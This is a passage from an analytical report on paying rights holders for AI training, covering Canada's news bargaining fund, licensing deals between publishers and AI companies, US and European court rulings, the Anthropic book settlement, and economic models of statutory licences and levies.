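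News Media Canada, the publishers' association, saw "zero evidence" of a government shift away from the Act after its chief executive, Paul Deegan, met the minister's office in August (Legree, 2026, *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift*). In November he again dismissed the reported deal as a rumour. A parliamentary committee has urged the government to uphold the Act in trade negotiations and to consider updating it for generative AI. But Miller has said that the Act and a similar law for streaming services "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would".

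The November 2026 budget suggests a move towards public money instead. Geist, a longstanding critic of the Act, counts about C$1.5 billion in new or renewed support for culture and news. This includes roughly C$500 million in tax credits for journalists' wages, which broadcasters can now also claim, and a permanent doubling of a programme that funds local reporting. He concludes that the government has largely abandoned its policy of making platforms pay, but that goes further than the evidence, since the Act remains in force and Google is still paying.

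No platform can cancel tax money by leaving, but the money depends on the government of the day, which is awkward for newsrooms that report on that government. Tax money is also not necessarily more stable. The budget's C$600 million for film, television and music covers one year, while the Google agreement runs for five.

### One payer and an end date

For publishers, the fund is better than the Australian deals of 2021. It reaches more than 400 businesses, including small radio stations that no platform would have approached, and every recipient knows the rule that sets its share. The total also rises with inflation and does not depend on a publisher's bargaining skill, so publishers can plan around it.

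The agreement's weakness is that Google contributes only because it judged C$100 million a year preferable to compulsory bargaining or to running a search engine without Canadian news. When the exemption expires in October 2029, Google can make that choice again. Publishers would still have their right to arbitration, but Google could avoid arbitration by removing news, as Meta did.

Removing news would probably hurt Google more than it hurt Meta, because people use a search engine to find particular things and can switch if it fails to find them. That is the main reason to expect some payment after 2029. But this reason may weaken as Google's AI summaries replace lists of links, and if Meta were allowed to carry news again without paying, Google would have a good argument for paying less. Canada has no equivalent of Australia's new charge, so the renewal will depend mainly on how much Google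 thinks it needs Canadian news at the time.

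## Bilateral AI content deals

Google pays Canadian publishers because the law would otherwise make it bargain with them. No law forces AI companies to bargain, yet *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports about 280 content deals between AI companies and rights holders by April 2026. The companies pay because they want material they cannot copy from the open web, or because they fear losing in court. The price depends on how much of that material the seller has and how much legal risk it poses.

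### What a developer buys

A deal can cover an archive, live access, display or a release from legal claims, and many contracts combine several of these.

An archive is a body of past work that the developer uses for training. The publisher usually delivers clean, dated files, which may include paywalled articles. A model keeps what it has learned after the contract ends, so taking the files back is of little use to the publisher, and its bargaining power is greatest before it delivers them.

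Live access lets an AI product look up current material while it answers a question. Perplexity, an AI search company, bought live access from Gannett, which publishes *USA Today* and more than 200 local newspapers. Past access soon loses most of its value, so the buyer has to keep paying, and the seller can cut off access.

Display is the right to show extracts or summaries, usually with the publisher's name and a link. The German publisher Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI lets ChatGPT summarise articles from the publisher's newspapers, including paid articles, and link to the originals. Axel Springer hopes to gain readers as well as money.

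In a release, the rights holder gives up claims over past copying. Warner Music Group settled its lawsuits against the music generator companies Suno and Udio when it signed licences with them in November 2025.

It is not always clear which of these a developer has paid for. Regan Smith, a lawyer for the American publishers' association News/Media Alliance, writes in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* that some developers claim to license only "access to" works (Smith, 2025). This lets them avoid conceding that training needs permission.

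### Reported prices

Few buyers or sellers publish their prices. The figures below marked "press" come from news reports, usually based on unnamed sources. The others come from the companies' own accounts or statements.

| Seller and buyer | What the deal covers | Price | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Current and past articles, for training and display | Over $250 million in five years, partly as credit for OpenAI's services | Press |
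| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | Articles, recipes and sports coverage, for training and the Alexa assistant | $20–25 million a year | Press |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | News for Meta's AI products | Up to $50 million a year | Press |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI, 2023 | Articles, for training and display | Tens of millions of euros over three years | Press |
| Reddit with Google and others, by early 2024 | Users' posts, past and live | $203 million over two to three years | Company |
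| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft, 2024 | Academic books and articles | $10 million at first, then yearly payments to 2027 | Company |
| Wiley and an unnamed developer, 2024 | Academic books already in print, for training | $23 million | Company |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | Selected older non-fiction, for three years of training | $5,000 per book | Press |

These sums are small for both sides. News Corp's contract with OpenAI brings in about $50 million a year, roughly half a per cent of its revenue. Amazon's payments to the New York Times come to about one per cent of the newspaper's revenue. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government's assessment of the economic effects of changing copyright law, compares the £2.2 billion market for training data with the £197 billion invested in AI worldwide in 2024, a ratio of about one per cent. Developers could therefore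 afford to pay much more for data if they had to.

Many other deals have no public price. Meta signed a contract with Reuters in 2024 and added CNN, Fox News and Le Monde, among others, in December 2025. Warner Music did not disclose what Suno pays, but Suno agreed to replace its models with ones trained on licensed music and to let artists decide whether users can imitate their names and voices.

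### How bargaining sets the price

Suppose a news archive is worth $50 million to a developer. Without a deal, the developer can still train on copies it has collected from the web, which are worth $42 million to it, so it will pay at most $8 million for a licence. The publisher would lose $3 million by signing, perhaps because some readers would ask the chatbot instead of subscribing, so it will not accept less than that. A deal therefore creates a gain of $5 million. If the two sides split it equally, the price is $3 million plus half of $5 million, or $5.5 million.

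If the courts rule against unlicensed training and the developer's fallback falls to $20 million, it will pay up to $30 million for a licence. The gain from a deal grows to $27 million, and an equal split gives a price of $16.5 million. The price triples because the developer has a worse alternative, although the archive is no better and the publisher's loss is the same.

The value of the fallback, training without a licence, depends on how likely the developer is to lose a lawsuit. Suppose unlicensed training is worth $50 million if it is legal, but losing in court would cost the developer $40 million because it would have to withdraw the model and train a new one. A 20% chance of losing would cost it $8 million on average, so the fallback is worth $42 million. With a 75% chance, the fallback is worth $20 million.

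| Chance that the developer loses in court | Developer's fallback | Most it will pay | Price with an equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $48 million | $2 million | No deal |
| 20% | $42 million | $8 million | $5.5 million |
| 50% | $30 million | $20 million | $11.5 million |
| 75% | $20 million | $30 million | $16.5 million |

With these figures, each ten-percentage-point rise in the risk adds $2 million to the price, and the publisher gets no offer worth accepting if the risk is below 7.5%. If the publisher could also expect to win damages for itself, it would hold out for more and the price would be higher.

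The equal split is an assumption. A publisher that urgently needs cash might keep only a fifth of the gain, and its price would then rise only from $4 million to $8.4 million. The developer may also be able to buy a similar archive elsewhere. If doing so left it $40 million better off, its fallback would always be worth at least that much, and the price could not exceed $6.5 million however the courts ruled. Publishers whose work is easy to replace therefore earn little.

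Sellers can also weaken a developer's fallback without going to court. Reddit once let automated programs copy its pages, then began to require authorisation, and has since signed major licences with OpenAI and Google. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, now blocks AI crawlers by default on content creators' sites unless the AI company pays. The UK government cites an estimate that 79% of the top news sites have some protection against AI copying. Blocking works best for new material, because it does nothing about copies that developers already hold.

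Publishers often license content to one AI company while suing another. The New York Times, which licenses its work to Amazon, has sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. News Corp licenses content to OpenAI and Meta, and its subsidiary Dow Jones is suing Perplexity. Winning a case against one developer would let publishers ask the others for a higher price.

### How court rulings move prices

Williams (2026) reported in November, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, that American courts have not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a count of 97 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States by late March. The White House considers training to be fair use, but recommended in March that Congress leave the question to the courts.

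Two 2025 rulings accepted training on books as fair use, and one of them, Judge Alsup's in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, covered books that the company had bought (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). If other courts follow him, a developer that wants a novel for training can buy one copy and scan it instead of licensing it. That option is very cheap and leaves the novelist's publisher with little to sell except convenience. Developers can't use it for material that nobody sells as a copy, such as a publisher's internal database or tomorrow's news.

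Judge Chhabria's ruling for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* is less reassuring for developers because he attributed the result to the plaintiffs' weak case. Each decision depends on the facts before the judge (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026).

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeal court to rule on AI training, holding that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write these short summaries of points of law, and Ross used them to train a research tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters had refused to give Ross a licence, as the bargaining model would predict. A licence would have created a competitor, and Westlaw's expected loss was probably more than a start-up could pay.

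Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reads the judgment as depending on the model's use in a product that competed with the source of its training data. Madigan (2026) draws a broader lesson in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, but he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI. The decision binds only federal courts in and around Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, while most of the big AI cases are in California and New York.

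Brinsa's narrower reading seems right. If so, the ruling should raise prices most for sellers whose buyers compete with them directly, such as a news publisher negotiating with a service that answers questions about the day's news. A novelist negotiating with the maker of a general chatbot should gain less.

Under the EU's opt-out rule, a copyright owner has a training right to license only after opting out properly. This requirement can be strict. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court ruled against a photographer whose picture was in the LAION image collection, partly because software at the time could not read the opt-out on the website that hosted the picture. However, the two Munich judgments for the music society GEMA, against OpenAI and Suno, give developers a reason to buy a licence even if their training was lawful, because they may still be liable when their models reproduce a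 work.

In the UK, training AI on copyrighted work without permission is usually unlawful unless an exception applies, but developers can avoid the rule by training elsewhere. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court held that an image generator trained abroad was not an infringing copy when the company brought it into the country. That ruling was under appeal in March 2026. For now, the prices British publishers can charge for licences depend heavily on court rulings in other countries. The UK government expects little growth in licences for publicly available work if training stays legal elsewhere, but thinks a worldwide shift towards licensing is possible if American courts rule for rights holders.

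### Who receives the money

The UK government's assessment found that most reported deals are between large rights holders and large developers. It counted about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the seller's parent company was British. The buyers were four American AI companies.

Negotiating costs explain much of this concentration. If drafting and agreeing a contract costs the two sides $200,000, the deal in the earlier example is still worthwhile because it creates a gain of $5 million. A deal for a local newspaper's archive might create a gain of only $50,000, so the two sides would not pursue it.

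A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, so the licence fee belongs to the newspaper rather than the writers unless a contract or law provides otherwise. Le Monde shares a quarter of its AI income with its journalists, under an agreement that grew out of French rules on press publishers' rights. The UK government notes that it is often unclear whether deals pay anything to freelancers or to small companies that supply the large rights holders.

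Book publishers share licensing income with authors in different ways. HarperCollins asked authors for permission and offered them $2,500 per book, half of the $5,000 fee. Taylor & Francis pays royalties under authors' existing contracts, but some complained that it sold access to their work without consulting them. Reddit pays its users nothing from the $203 million of contracts that license their posts.

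Individual creators also struggle to find out whether they have a claim. In a survey by an artists' collecting society, 22% of respondents said developers had used their work for training, and 63% were unsure. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless proposes no intervention in the licensing market for now. Many creative industry groups had asked the government not to intervene in licensing but to make developers disclose their training data, which they expected to lead to better licences.

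### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest payment to authors so far came from a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

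Anthropic's copyright payout covers 482,460 books. A book qualifies only if it has an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and its copyright owner registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books. The books covered equal about 7% of that number, though the downloads included many duplicates. Several Italian publishers asked the court to add their books, but the judge refused. Owners of unlisted books can still sue.

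Each listed book earns the same amount, however well it sold:

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Settlement fund | $1.5 billion |
| Lawyers' fees, expenses, administration and awards to the lead plaintiffs | $122.5 million |
| Left for owners | $1,377.5 million |
| Books claimed by April 2026 | 440,490 (91.3% of the list) |
| Payment per claimed book | about $3,127 |

For most trade books still under contract, the publisher takes half by default, which leaves the author about $1,560. Authors who have recovered their rights keep the whole sum. Publishers share in the money because Alsup defined the class to include everyone who owned the copyright interest at stake (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad practice in publishing, calculates that Bloomsbury will receive about $21 million for its 14,087 titles (*Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). Many authors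 resent the split. One reported that she will receive nothing for three of her books because her first publisher failed to register them, and that the same publisher will take half of the payment for two others.

The first instalment reached claimants in the last week of November 2026. Faisal reports $2,203.56 for each of nearly 450,000 books, or about $1,100 for an author who splits the money equally with a publisher. Claimants will receive the rest after Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund.

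The settlement is not a levy, because no statute fixed the sum and only one company pays, for its own conduct. It is not a licence either, because Anthropic received no permission to use the books in future and must destroy the pirated files. Owners gave up claims over past copying of the listed books, but kept any claims over what Anthropic's models produce and over its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. HarperCollins's $5,000, by comparison, bought three years of permission and did not compensate for any past wrong.

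Like an extended collective licence, the settlement binds owners who do nothing. Owners of 1,802 books opted out in time. The owners of roughly 40,000 others neither filed a claim nor opted out, so they gave up their past claims and will receive nothing.

The settlement amount reflects what each side could have expected at trial. A jury could have awarded from $750 per book for ordinary infringement to $150,000 per book for deliberate infringement, or between $362 million and $72 billion for the whole list. The authors accepted about 2% of the maximum because they might have lost, would have faced years of appeals, and could have had a multibillion-dollar award struck down as excessive. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued separately in the hope of winning more.

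The settlement sets no legal precedent and should affect licence prices only modestly. It shows developers that piracy can be expensive, but under the same judge's ruling they can still buy and scan books as a cheap alternative.

### Should contracts be left to set the price?

Prasad and Padilla (2025) make the best-developed economic case for private deals in *Generative AI Models at the Gate*. Both are economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, and IFPI, the record industry's international federation, commissioned the paper. They argue that developers who train on works without paying are free-riding on the people who invested in them. Investment would then fall, and eventually the quality of AI models would too, because models need good human work to learn from. They conclude that rights holders should be able to refuse a use, and that the two sides should negotiate the terms. They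 reject statutory licences and levies as a downgrade of the owners' rights, and see no economic reason to adopt them.

The free-riding argument supports payment, but a levy would also provide that, so the case for contracts depends on the right to refuse. In the bargaining example, a law that let the developer use the archive for $4 million would rule out the prices of $5.5 million and $16.5 million, because the developer could always choose the official fee. A tribunal that set the fee too low would reduce the investment that Prasad and Padilla want to protect. Smith adds that fixing terms by law now would freeze the market while its participants are still working out what AI products need. She attributes some of the current difficulties to the uncertainty of a new market, not to any inherent problem with large-scale licensing.

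This case is strongest for the recorded music industry, which funded it. Three companies control most of the world's commercially recorded music, so a developer can license a large share of it in three negotiations. The case is much weaker for copyright owners whom no developer would ever approach, because their right to refuse a licence has value only if someone has a reason to ask for one.

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans (2026) starts by assuming that transaction costs make negotiation impossible. The paper's 2024 draft gives the reasons: one training set can contain hundreds of thousands of books, nobody can easily tell how much each book improved the model, and each side has information that the other lacks.

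Gans then models the harm. Suppose the amounts readers would pay for a work are spread evenly from $0 to $20. The creator's best price is $10, at which half of readers buy, so she earns $5 per potential reader. Now suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of giving each reader the same content for free. The work is then worth a fifth less to every reader, so her best price falls to $8 and she earns $4 per potential reader.

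If the law bans unlicensed training, creators keep the extra income from their work, but AI costs more to develop. If the law allows it freely, creators lose some of that income and AI costs less to develop. Gans finds that free use is better for society when the content cuts training costs by a lot relative to the harm it causes. A third rule does better than either. It lets developers train on everything, but creators who later suffer harm above a set threshold can sue for their lost profits, which gives them more reason to invest than under free use. The threshold should be low, as long as the AI company can afford the claims.

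The 280 deals show that large sellers can negotiate, and Gans accepts that negotiation may also be possible where a product draws on identifiable sources, as with live access. Some of the model's assumptions limit what it shows. It treats harm as a chatbot giving away a particular work, so a translator who loses commissions because a chatbot translates well, without copying her work, would get nothing. It also assumes that everyone learns how much each creator has lost, whereas most artists in the British survey did not even know whether developers had used their work.

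The Anthropic settlement gives a rough idea of what it costs to pay copyright owners after their work has been used. The reserve for administration and other future expenses is $18.2 million, or about $41 per claimed book, before any lawyers' fees. That is small beside a payment of $3,127 per book, but more than most web pages or photographs would ever earn. It covers only checking who owned each book. Gans's rule would also require evidence of each owner's lost profits, which would cost far more. The settlement avoided that expense by paying the same amount for every book.

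## A statutory payment for AI training

Copyright owners can be paid through a private contract, if an AI company chooses to approach them, or through a lawsuit, if they can afford one. A law could instead make every AI company pay, either for training on protected work or for what it sells afterwards. Scholars and governments have proposed several versions, which differ in what triggers the payment, how it is calculated and whether an author can refuse.

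### Three kinds of payment and a veto

A statutory licence for training would let any developer copy protected works without the owner's consent, in return for a fee set by a public authority. The American licence that lets streaming services reproduce songs already works this way.

Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia, two European copyright scholars, would also let developers train on protected works without permission, but they would give authors and performers a right to payment that they cannot sign away. If a novelist has transferred all her rights to her publisher, an ordinary licence fee of €1,000 would go to the publisher. With an unwaivable right, she would receive her share whatever the contract says.

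Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposes a levy on companies that offer generative AI, because their products can replace human work. A company would owe the levy when it sells the service, wherever and however it trained the model. Collecting societies could put the money into social and cultural funds for authors. Authors could not refuse, because they have no right over an AI-generated story that doesn't copy their work.

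In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) reject levies and compulsory licences in favour of a new exclusive right to license AI training, which they call a "learnright". It would settle the argument over fair use in the United States, because developers would need permission even if copyright did not require it. They expect reasonable market prices because AI can learn from many sources, but this also means that most owners could charge very little.

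| Proposal | What triggers payment | Base | Can the author refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory licence | Training | Rate set by an authority, often a share of revenue | No |
| Unwaivable remuneration right | Training | Fair payment to authors and performers | No, and she cannot give up the payment |
| Output levy | Selling a generative AI service | The provider's revenue | No |
| Learnright | Training | Whatever the two sides agree | Yes |

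Who pays depends on whether the law charges for training or for output. If one company trains a model on novels but uses it only to sort insurance claims, and another rents a model to write romances for sale, the first owes a payment for training and the second owes an output levy. A company can avoid a payment for training by training abroad, unless the law makes payment a condition of selling the model at home, but it can avoid an output levy only by leaving the market.

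### The European Union

European law currently gives most rights holders no payment for AI training. In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, a publisher is suing Google in Hungary over answers from its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges on 3 November. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but he still took the view that the exception for text and data mining covers the copies made in training. When a chatbot looks up articles to answer a question, however, he considered this an online use that the press publishers' right can cover. The Court need not follow him, but if it does, a developer that respects opt-outs will owe nothing for training in the EU unless lawmakers create a new payment.

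The European Parliament called for new rules on 10 March 2026, as Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reported. Its legal affairs committee had set out the position in the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which it adopted by 17 votes to 3. The committee opposes giving AI companies a global licence for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. It wants copyright owners to remain free to refuse and prices to be negotiated, with voluntary collective licences for each sector. It also asks the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to look for a way to pay promptly for past uses.

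The committee had commissioned two studies, one by Peukert and one by the legal scholar Nicola Lucchi, and both recommended a statutory payment. The committee instead sided with rights holders who, like the record companies, want to keep their veto.

Axel Voss, the member who drafted the report, takes a different view in his explanatory statement, which members do not vote on. He wants AI companies to pay an immediate flat-rate fee of 5 to 7% of their worldwide turnover until permanent rules exist. This does not strictly contradict the committee's position, since the fee would compensate for past and current use and would not permanently replace licensing. But for a company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, the fee would equal 25 to 35% of its EU sales, and some companies might prefer to leave the EU market.

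The Commission held a consultation from 29 September to 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Two organisations that favour open access to information responded by proposing different kinds of levy. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) calls for a levy that would pay into a general fund for open information, without giving any individual a right to payment. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a collective payment tied to training, arguing that individual licensing cannot cover most of the material. Open Future builds on an earlier call for a European content levy by Mistral, the French AI developer. A levy would give Mistral legal certainty at a known price, and its American competitors would have to pay it too.

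The governments of Germany and ten other member states also asked for new copyright rules in November, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). By 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) counted thirteen countries that want AI companies to pay creators. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*, describes the German position paper of 27 November, which proposes charging for AI output that competes directly with human work. Under this proposal, copyright owners who allow training would receive royalties through collecting societies, and those who opt out could negotiate their own licences.

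An owner who does nothing gets nothing today, but would get a royalty under the German plan. The plan leaves open the fee and the meaning of "direct competition". A generated film score competes with composers, but it is much harder to say whether a chatbot's answer about roasting a chicken competes with a cookbook.

Thirteen governments cannot pass an EU law by themselves. The Commission has to propose it, and then the Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree to it.

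### Britain, India and Brazil

The UK government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out in December 2024 and dropped it in March 2026, after most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation opposed it. Creative industries expected an opt-out to be impractical, while some AI developers thought the plan was stricter than the rules in other countries. None of the four options in the consultation was a statutory licence or a levy. The government now says it will not change copyright law until it is confident that a reform would work.

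An Indian government committee proposed a full statutory licence in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they can lawfully access, and copyright owners could not opt out. Once a developer earned money from its system, it would pay a share of its revenue to a single collecting body, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for free text and data mining, with an opt-out for owners. The government put the plan out for public comment. The plan would require a change to India's Copyright Act.

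Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would let copyright owners forbid the use of their works in training and require commercial developers to pay those who did not. The amount would depend partly on the developer's size and on how much its product competes with the original works. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which must also approve it.

No large jurisdiction has put a statutory payment for AI training into practice. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents issued up to June 2026. It found that the EU and the United States protect authors through procedures, such as opt-outs and published summaries of training data, rather than by entitling them to payment.

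### Paying for works that do not exist yet

Peukert makes the fullest economic case for a statutory licence. Paying for existing books and photographs does not produce more of them, so in his view the economic reason to pay is so that people keep creating new work. AI companies need new work because data loses value as it ages, quickly for news and slowly for literature.

Some evidence suggests that creators do withhold work. Four studies of image platforms found that contributions fell by about 20% after the platform introduced generative AI or let developers train on its images. It is less certain whether payment would bring creators back. Peukert cites research in which artists spent more time on their art when they expected to earn more from it, and a study finding that Italian opera flourished where Napoleon had introduced copyright.

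His model measures the value of AI to users as follows:

value = (share of existing works available for training)^2.88 × stock of works × (new works made ÷ new works needed)^0.5

The last ratio cannot exceed 1. The new works needed each month are 1.5% of the stock, assuming training data loses half its value in just under four years. The exponent of 2.88 means that losing part of the stock does more than proportional harm, because the remaining works are less representative.

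If nobody pays creators, they make only 78.6% of the new works needed, a figure that Peukert takes from Unsplash, a photography site. The value users place on AI is assumed to vary with the square root of that share, which is 0.887, so it falls by about 11%. The total benefit falls by about 21%, because each use is worth less and fewer people use AI. Producing the missing works would cost about $2.2 billion a year. Under a statutory licence, AI companies pay a royalty on their revenue that is just large enough to cover that cost after collecting societies deduct 10% for administration.

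The model compares this licence with three alternatives. Under a plain exception, developers train on everything and pay nothing. An exception with an opt-out, like the present EU rule, lets owners withdraw their works. In a licensing market, developers need permission and the two sides bargain over the royalty. With American survey data on what AI is worth to users, the results in billions of dollars a year are:

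| Regime | Users | AI companies | Creators, after costs | Administration | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory licence | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 | −0.2 | 98.8 |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | −3.8 | 84.6 |
| Exception | about 78 | about 2 | 0 | 0 | 79.8 |
| Exception with opt-out | about 72 | about 2 | 0 | 0 | 73.9 |
| Licensing market, best for creators | 25.0 | 0.6 | 43.0 | −5.0 | 63.6 |

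The statutory licence beats the licensing market, the next best regime, by $14.2 billion a year. Peukert calls this 14%, which is its share of the statutory licence's total. As a share of the licensing market's $84.6 billion, the gain is 17%.

Creators do far better when they bargain in the market than under the statutory licence. The licence covers the cost of their extra work and leaves them a combined $3 million, while bargaining leaves them $32.2 billion. This helps explain why organised rights holders are unenthusiastic about the statutory licence, even though an economist ranks it first.

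### Who pays the royalty

The best royalty takes about half of AI companies' revenue. Royalties come to about $2.4 billion, including the administrative share, and leave the companies with $2.3 billion. Peukert calls this royalty modest, which is true of the dollar amount but not of the rate.

Such a high rate does little harm in the model because competition between AI companies is almost perfect and prices start very low. With Peukert's values, a subscription costs about $5 a month without a royalty. A 50% royalty raises the price to about $10, and the company keeps about $4.80 of it, almost as much as before. Users pay about 99% of the royalty through higher prices. Only about 1% of them leave, because most value the service at far more than $10. In the EU, European users would therefore pay for most of the benefit to European creators, and American companies would pay very little.

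The model leaves out the cost of running AI, so a company's revenue after royalties is all profit. It also assumes that companies face nearly identical competitors. A company with more market power could already be charging close to the most users will pay, which would leave it less room to pass the royalty on.

The table puts the cost of administering licences at $3.8 billion. At 10% of royalties, that implies royalties of about $38 billion, or 97% of AI revenue. A subscription would then cost around $110, and about a quarter of users would cancel. In the existing market, publishers receive far less because developers bargain with them one at a time. The $14.2 billion is therefore a gain over a market in which creators negotiate as a single bloc.

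The published totals also appear to subtract administration twice. In the licensing market, royalties are about $38 billion. Subtracting $3.8 billion for administration and $2.2 billion for new works leaves roughly the $32.2 billion that the table gives as creators' income, but the total then deducts administration again. Counting it once gives about $99 billion for the statutory licence and $88.4 billion for the licensing market, a difference of about $10.6 billion. The order of the regimes stays the same.

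### What could change the ranking

Peukert warns that high administrative costs or weak competition can push the best royalty close to zero, which makes a free exception the better choice. With his other numbers unchanged, administrative costs would make the exception better only if collecting societies kept about nine-tenths of the money. If they kept half, the statutory licence would still be worth about $97 billion.

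The 10% figure comes from 19 of the 163 European societies on Peukert's list, mostly large ones in western Europe that handle music and printed text. Paying the owners of ordinary web pages would cost more. But Peukert does not want to track each work, and the royalty needs to reach people who will make new works, not everyone whose old work is in a training set.

The exponent of 0.5 on new works matters much more, because it determines how much users lose when too few new works are produced. At 0.05, the plain exception would do as well as the statutory licence, since the missing works would hardly affect AI. Peukert chose 0.5 by reasoning that older knowledge stays useful for years, but he says that the value is hard to estimate and differs between fields. A payment would be easier to justify for news than for novels, since data in one experiment with news recommendations lost half its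 value in 17 hours.

Peukert also admits that nobody knows how much an extra unit of data adds to what users gain, or what it costs to induce one more creative work. His model puts that cost at $1.64, based on an estimate for songs, and sets the stock at roughly 400 units to match users' valuation of AI. Multiplying 400 by 1.5%, by the 21.4% shortfall and by $1.64 gives about 2.1, the source of the $2.2 billion. That figure is not based on a count of real works or on creators' real costs, so a government cannot use it to decide how large a fund to set up. He says the numbers are illustrations, not policy advice, and offers an online version in which readers can change them.

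The evidence about creators' behaviour has a similar gap. Unsplash gives most of its photographs away, so its contributors were not giving up income when they stopped uploading. They may have stopped because they disliked their pictures being used for AI, in which case a royalty might not bring them back. Peukert accepts that none of the four studies can show whether money was the reason.

Peukert concludes that a regulator should err slightly on the high side when setting the royalty, and this advice depends less on the exact figures. In the model, a royalty that is too high only raises prices a little, whereas one that is too low leaves new works unmade and makes AI worse for everyone. With the published values, setting the rate ten percentage points too high costs society less than $0.2 billion a year, while setting it ten points too low costs about $8 billion. The advice still depends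 on the exponent, because if fresh work matters little to users, a rate that is too low also does little harm.

### When payment speeds up displacement

Peukert's model has no prices for human work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, by Lijuan Luo, Emaad Manzoor, Nathan Yang and Fan Yao, makes these prices central. It models a marketplace, such as the photo sellers Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, that trains an AI on its creators' work and sets the prices of both the AI and the human work. In this model, sharing AI revenue with creators pushes buyers towards the AI.

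There are two creators, one better than the other, and each buyer's taste lies somewhere between their styles. The further a creator's work is from a buyer's taste, the less it suits the buyer, while the AI can match each buyer's taste exactly. A creator who cannot cover her costs leaves, taking her training data with her.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the result with a numerical example, which can be scaled to 1,000 buyers. A perfect match with the stronger creator's work is worth $70 to a buyer, and a perfect match with the weaker creator's is worth $40. The AI's output is worth $55. Creators receive 30% of the sales of their own work and, if the law requires payment for training, 30% of AI sales, which they split equally.

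| | No payment for training | Payment required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of AI output | $55 | $55 |
| Price of creators' work | $35 | $62.50 |
| Buyers of the weaker creator's work | 49 | 0 |
| Buyers of the stronger creator's work | 349 | 75 |
| Buyers of AI output | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Buyers' surplus | $6,200 | $300 |
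| Platform's profit | $42,900 | $38,900 |

Without a statutory payment, the weaker creator must cover her costs from sales. If she cannot, she leaves and the AI gets worse, so the platform prices creators' work low enough that some buyers still choose hers. Once she receives a share of AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work to $62.50, and buyers switch to the AI, although it is neither better nor cheaper than before.

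The weaker creator is $7,100 better off despite losing every customer, while buyers lose nearly all their surplus. Total surplus rises from about $51,900 to $54,400 because more people get something that matches their taste. In this example, the platform would pay only if the law required it. When creators' costs are higher, protecting their sales becomes more expensive, and the platform may prefer to pay them for data.

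The effect weakens if buyers need a lot of effort to get what they want from the AI, because the weaker creator then wins back some customers. The model also takes the quality of creators' work as given, so it cannot show whether a photographer who lives on training income would keep making good new pictures, as Peukert's royalty is meant to ensure.

The two models also differ on the price of AI. In Peukert's model, competition keeps the price low, so a royalty raises it. In the marketplace model, the platform already charges as much as buyers will pay, and buyers lose through the price of human work instead. A levy could have either effect, depending on how much competition the AI company faces.

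The result applies best to stock-photo sites and other services that sell human and generated work side by side. Most companies that would owe a training levy are different. The maker of a general chatbot does not set the price of novels, so it cannot raise that price to steer readers towards its product. It also keeps its copies of a novelist's work after she stops writing, so it has no reason to protect her sales.

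Even there, the effect depends on how the law pays creators. In the model, a photographer receives AI money only while she stays on the platform and supplies her work. If a levy fund paid her whether or not she stayed, the payment would give her no reason to remain, and the platform would still have to protect her sales to keep her pictures.

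## How a common fund is divided

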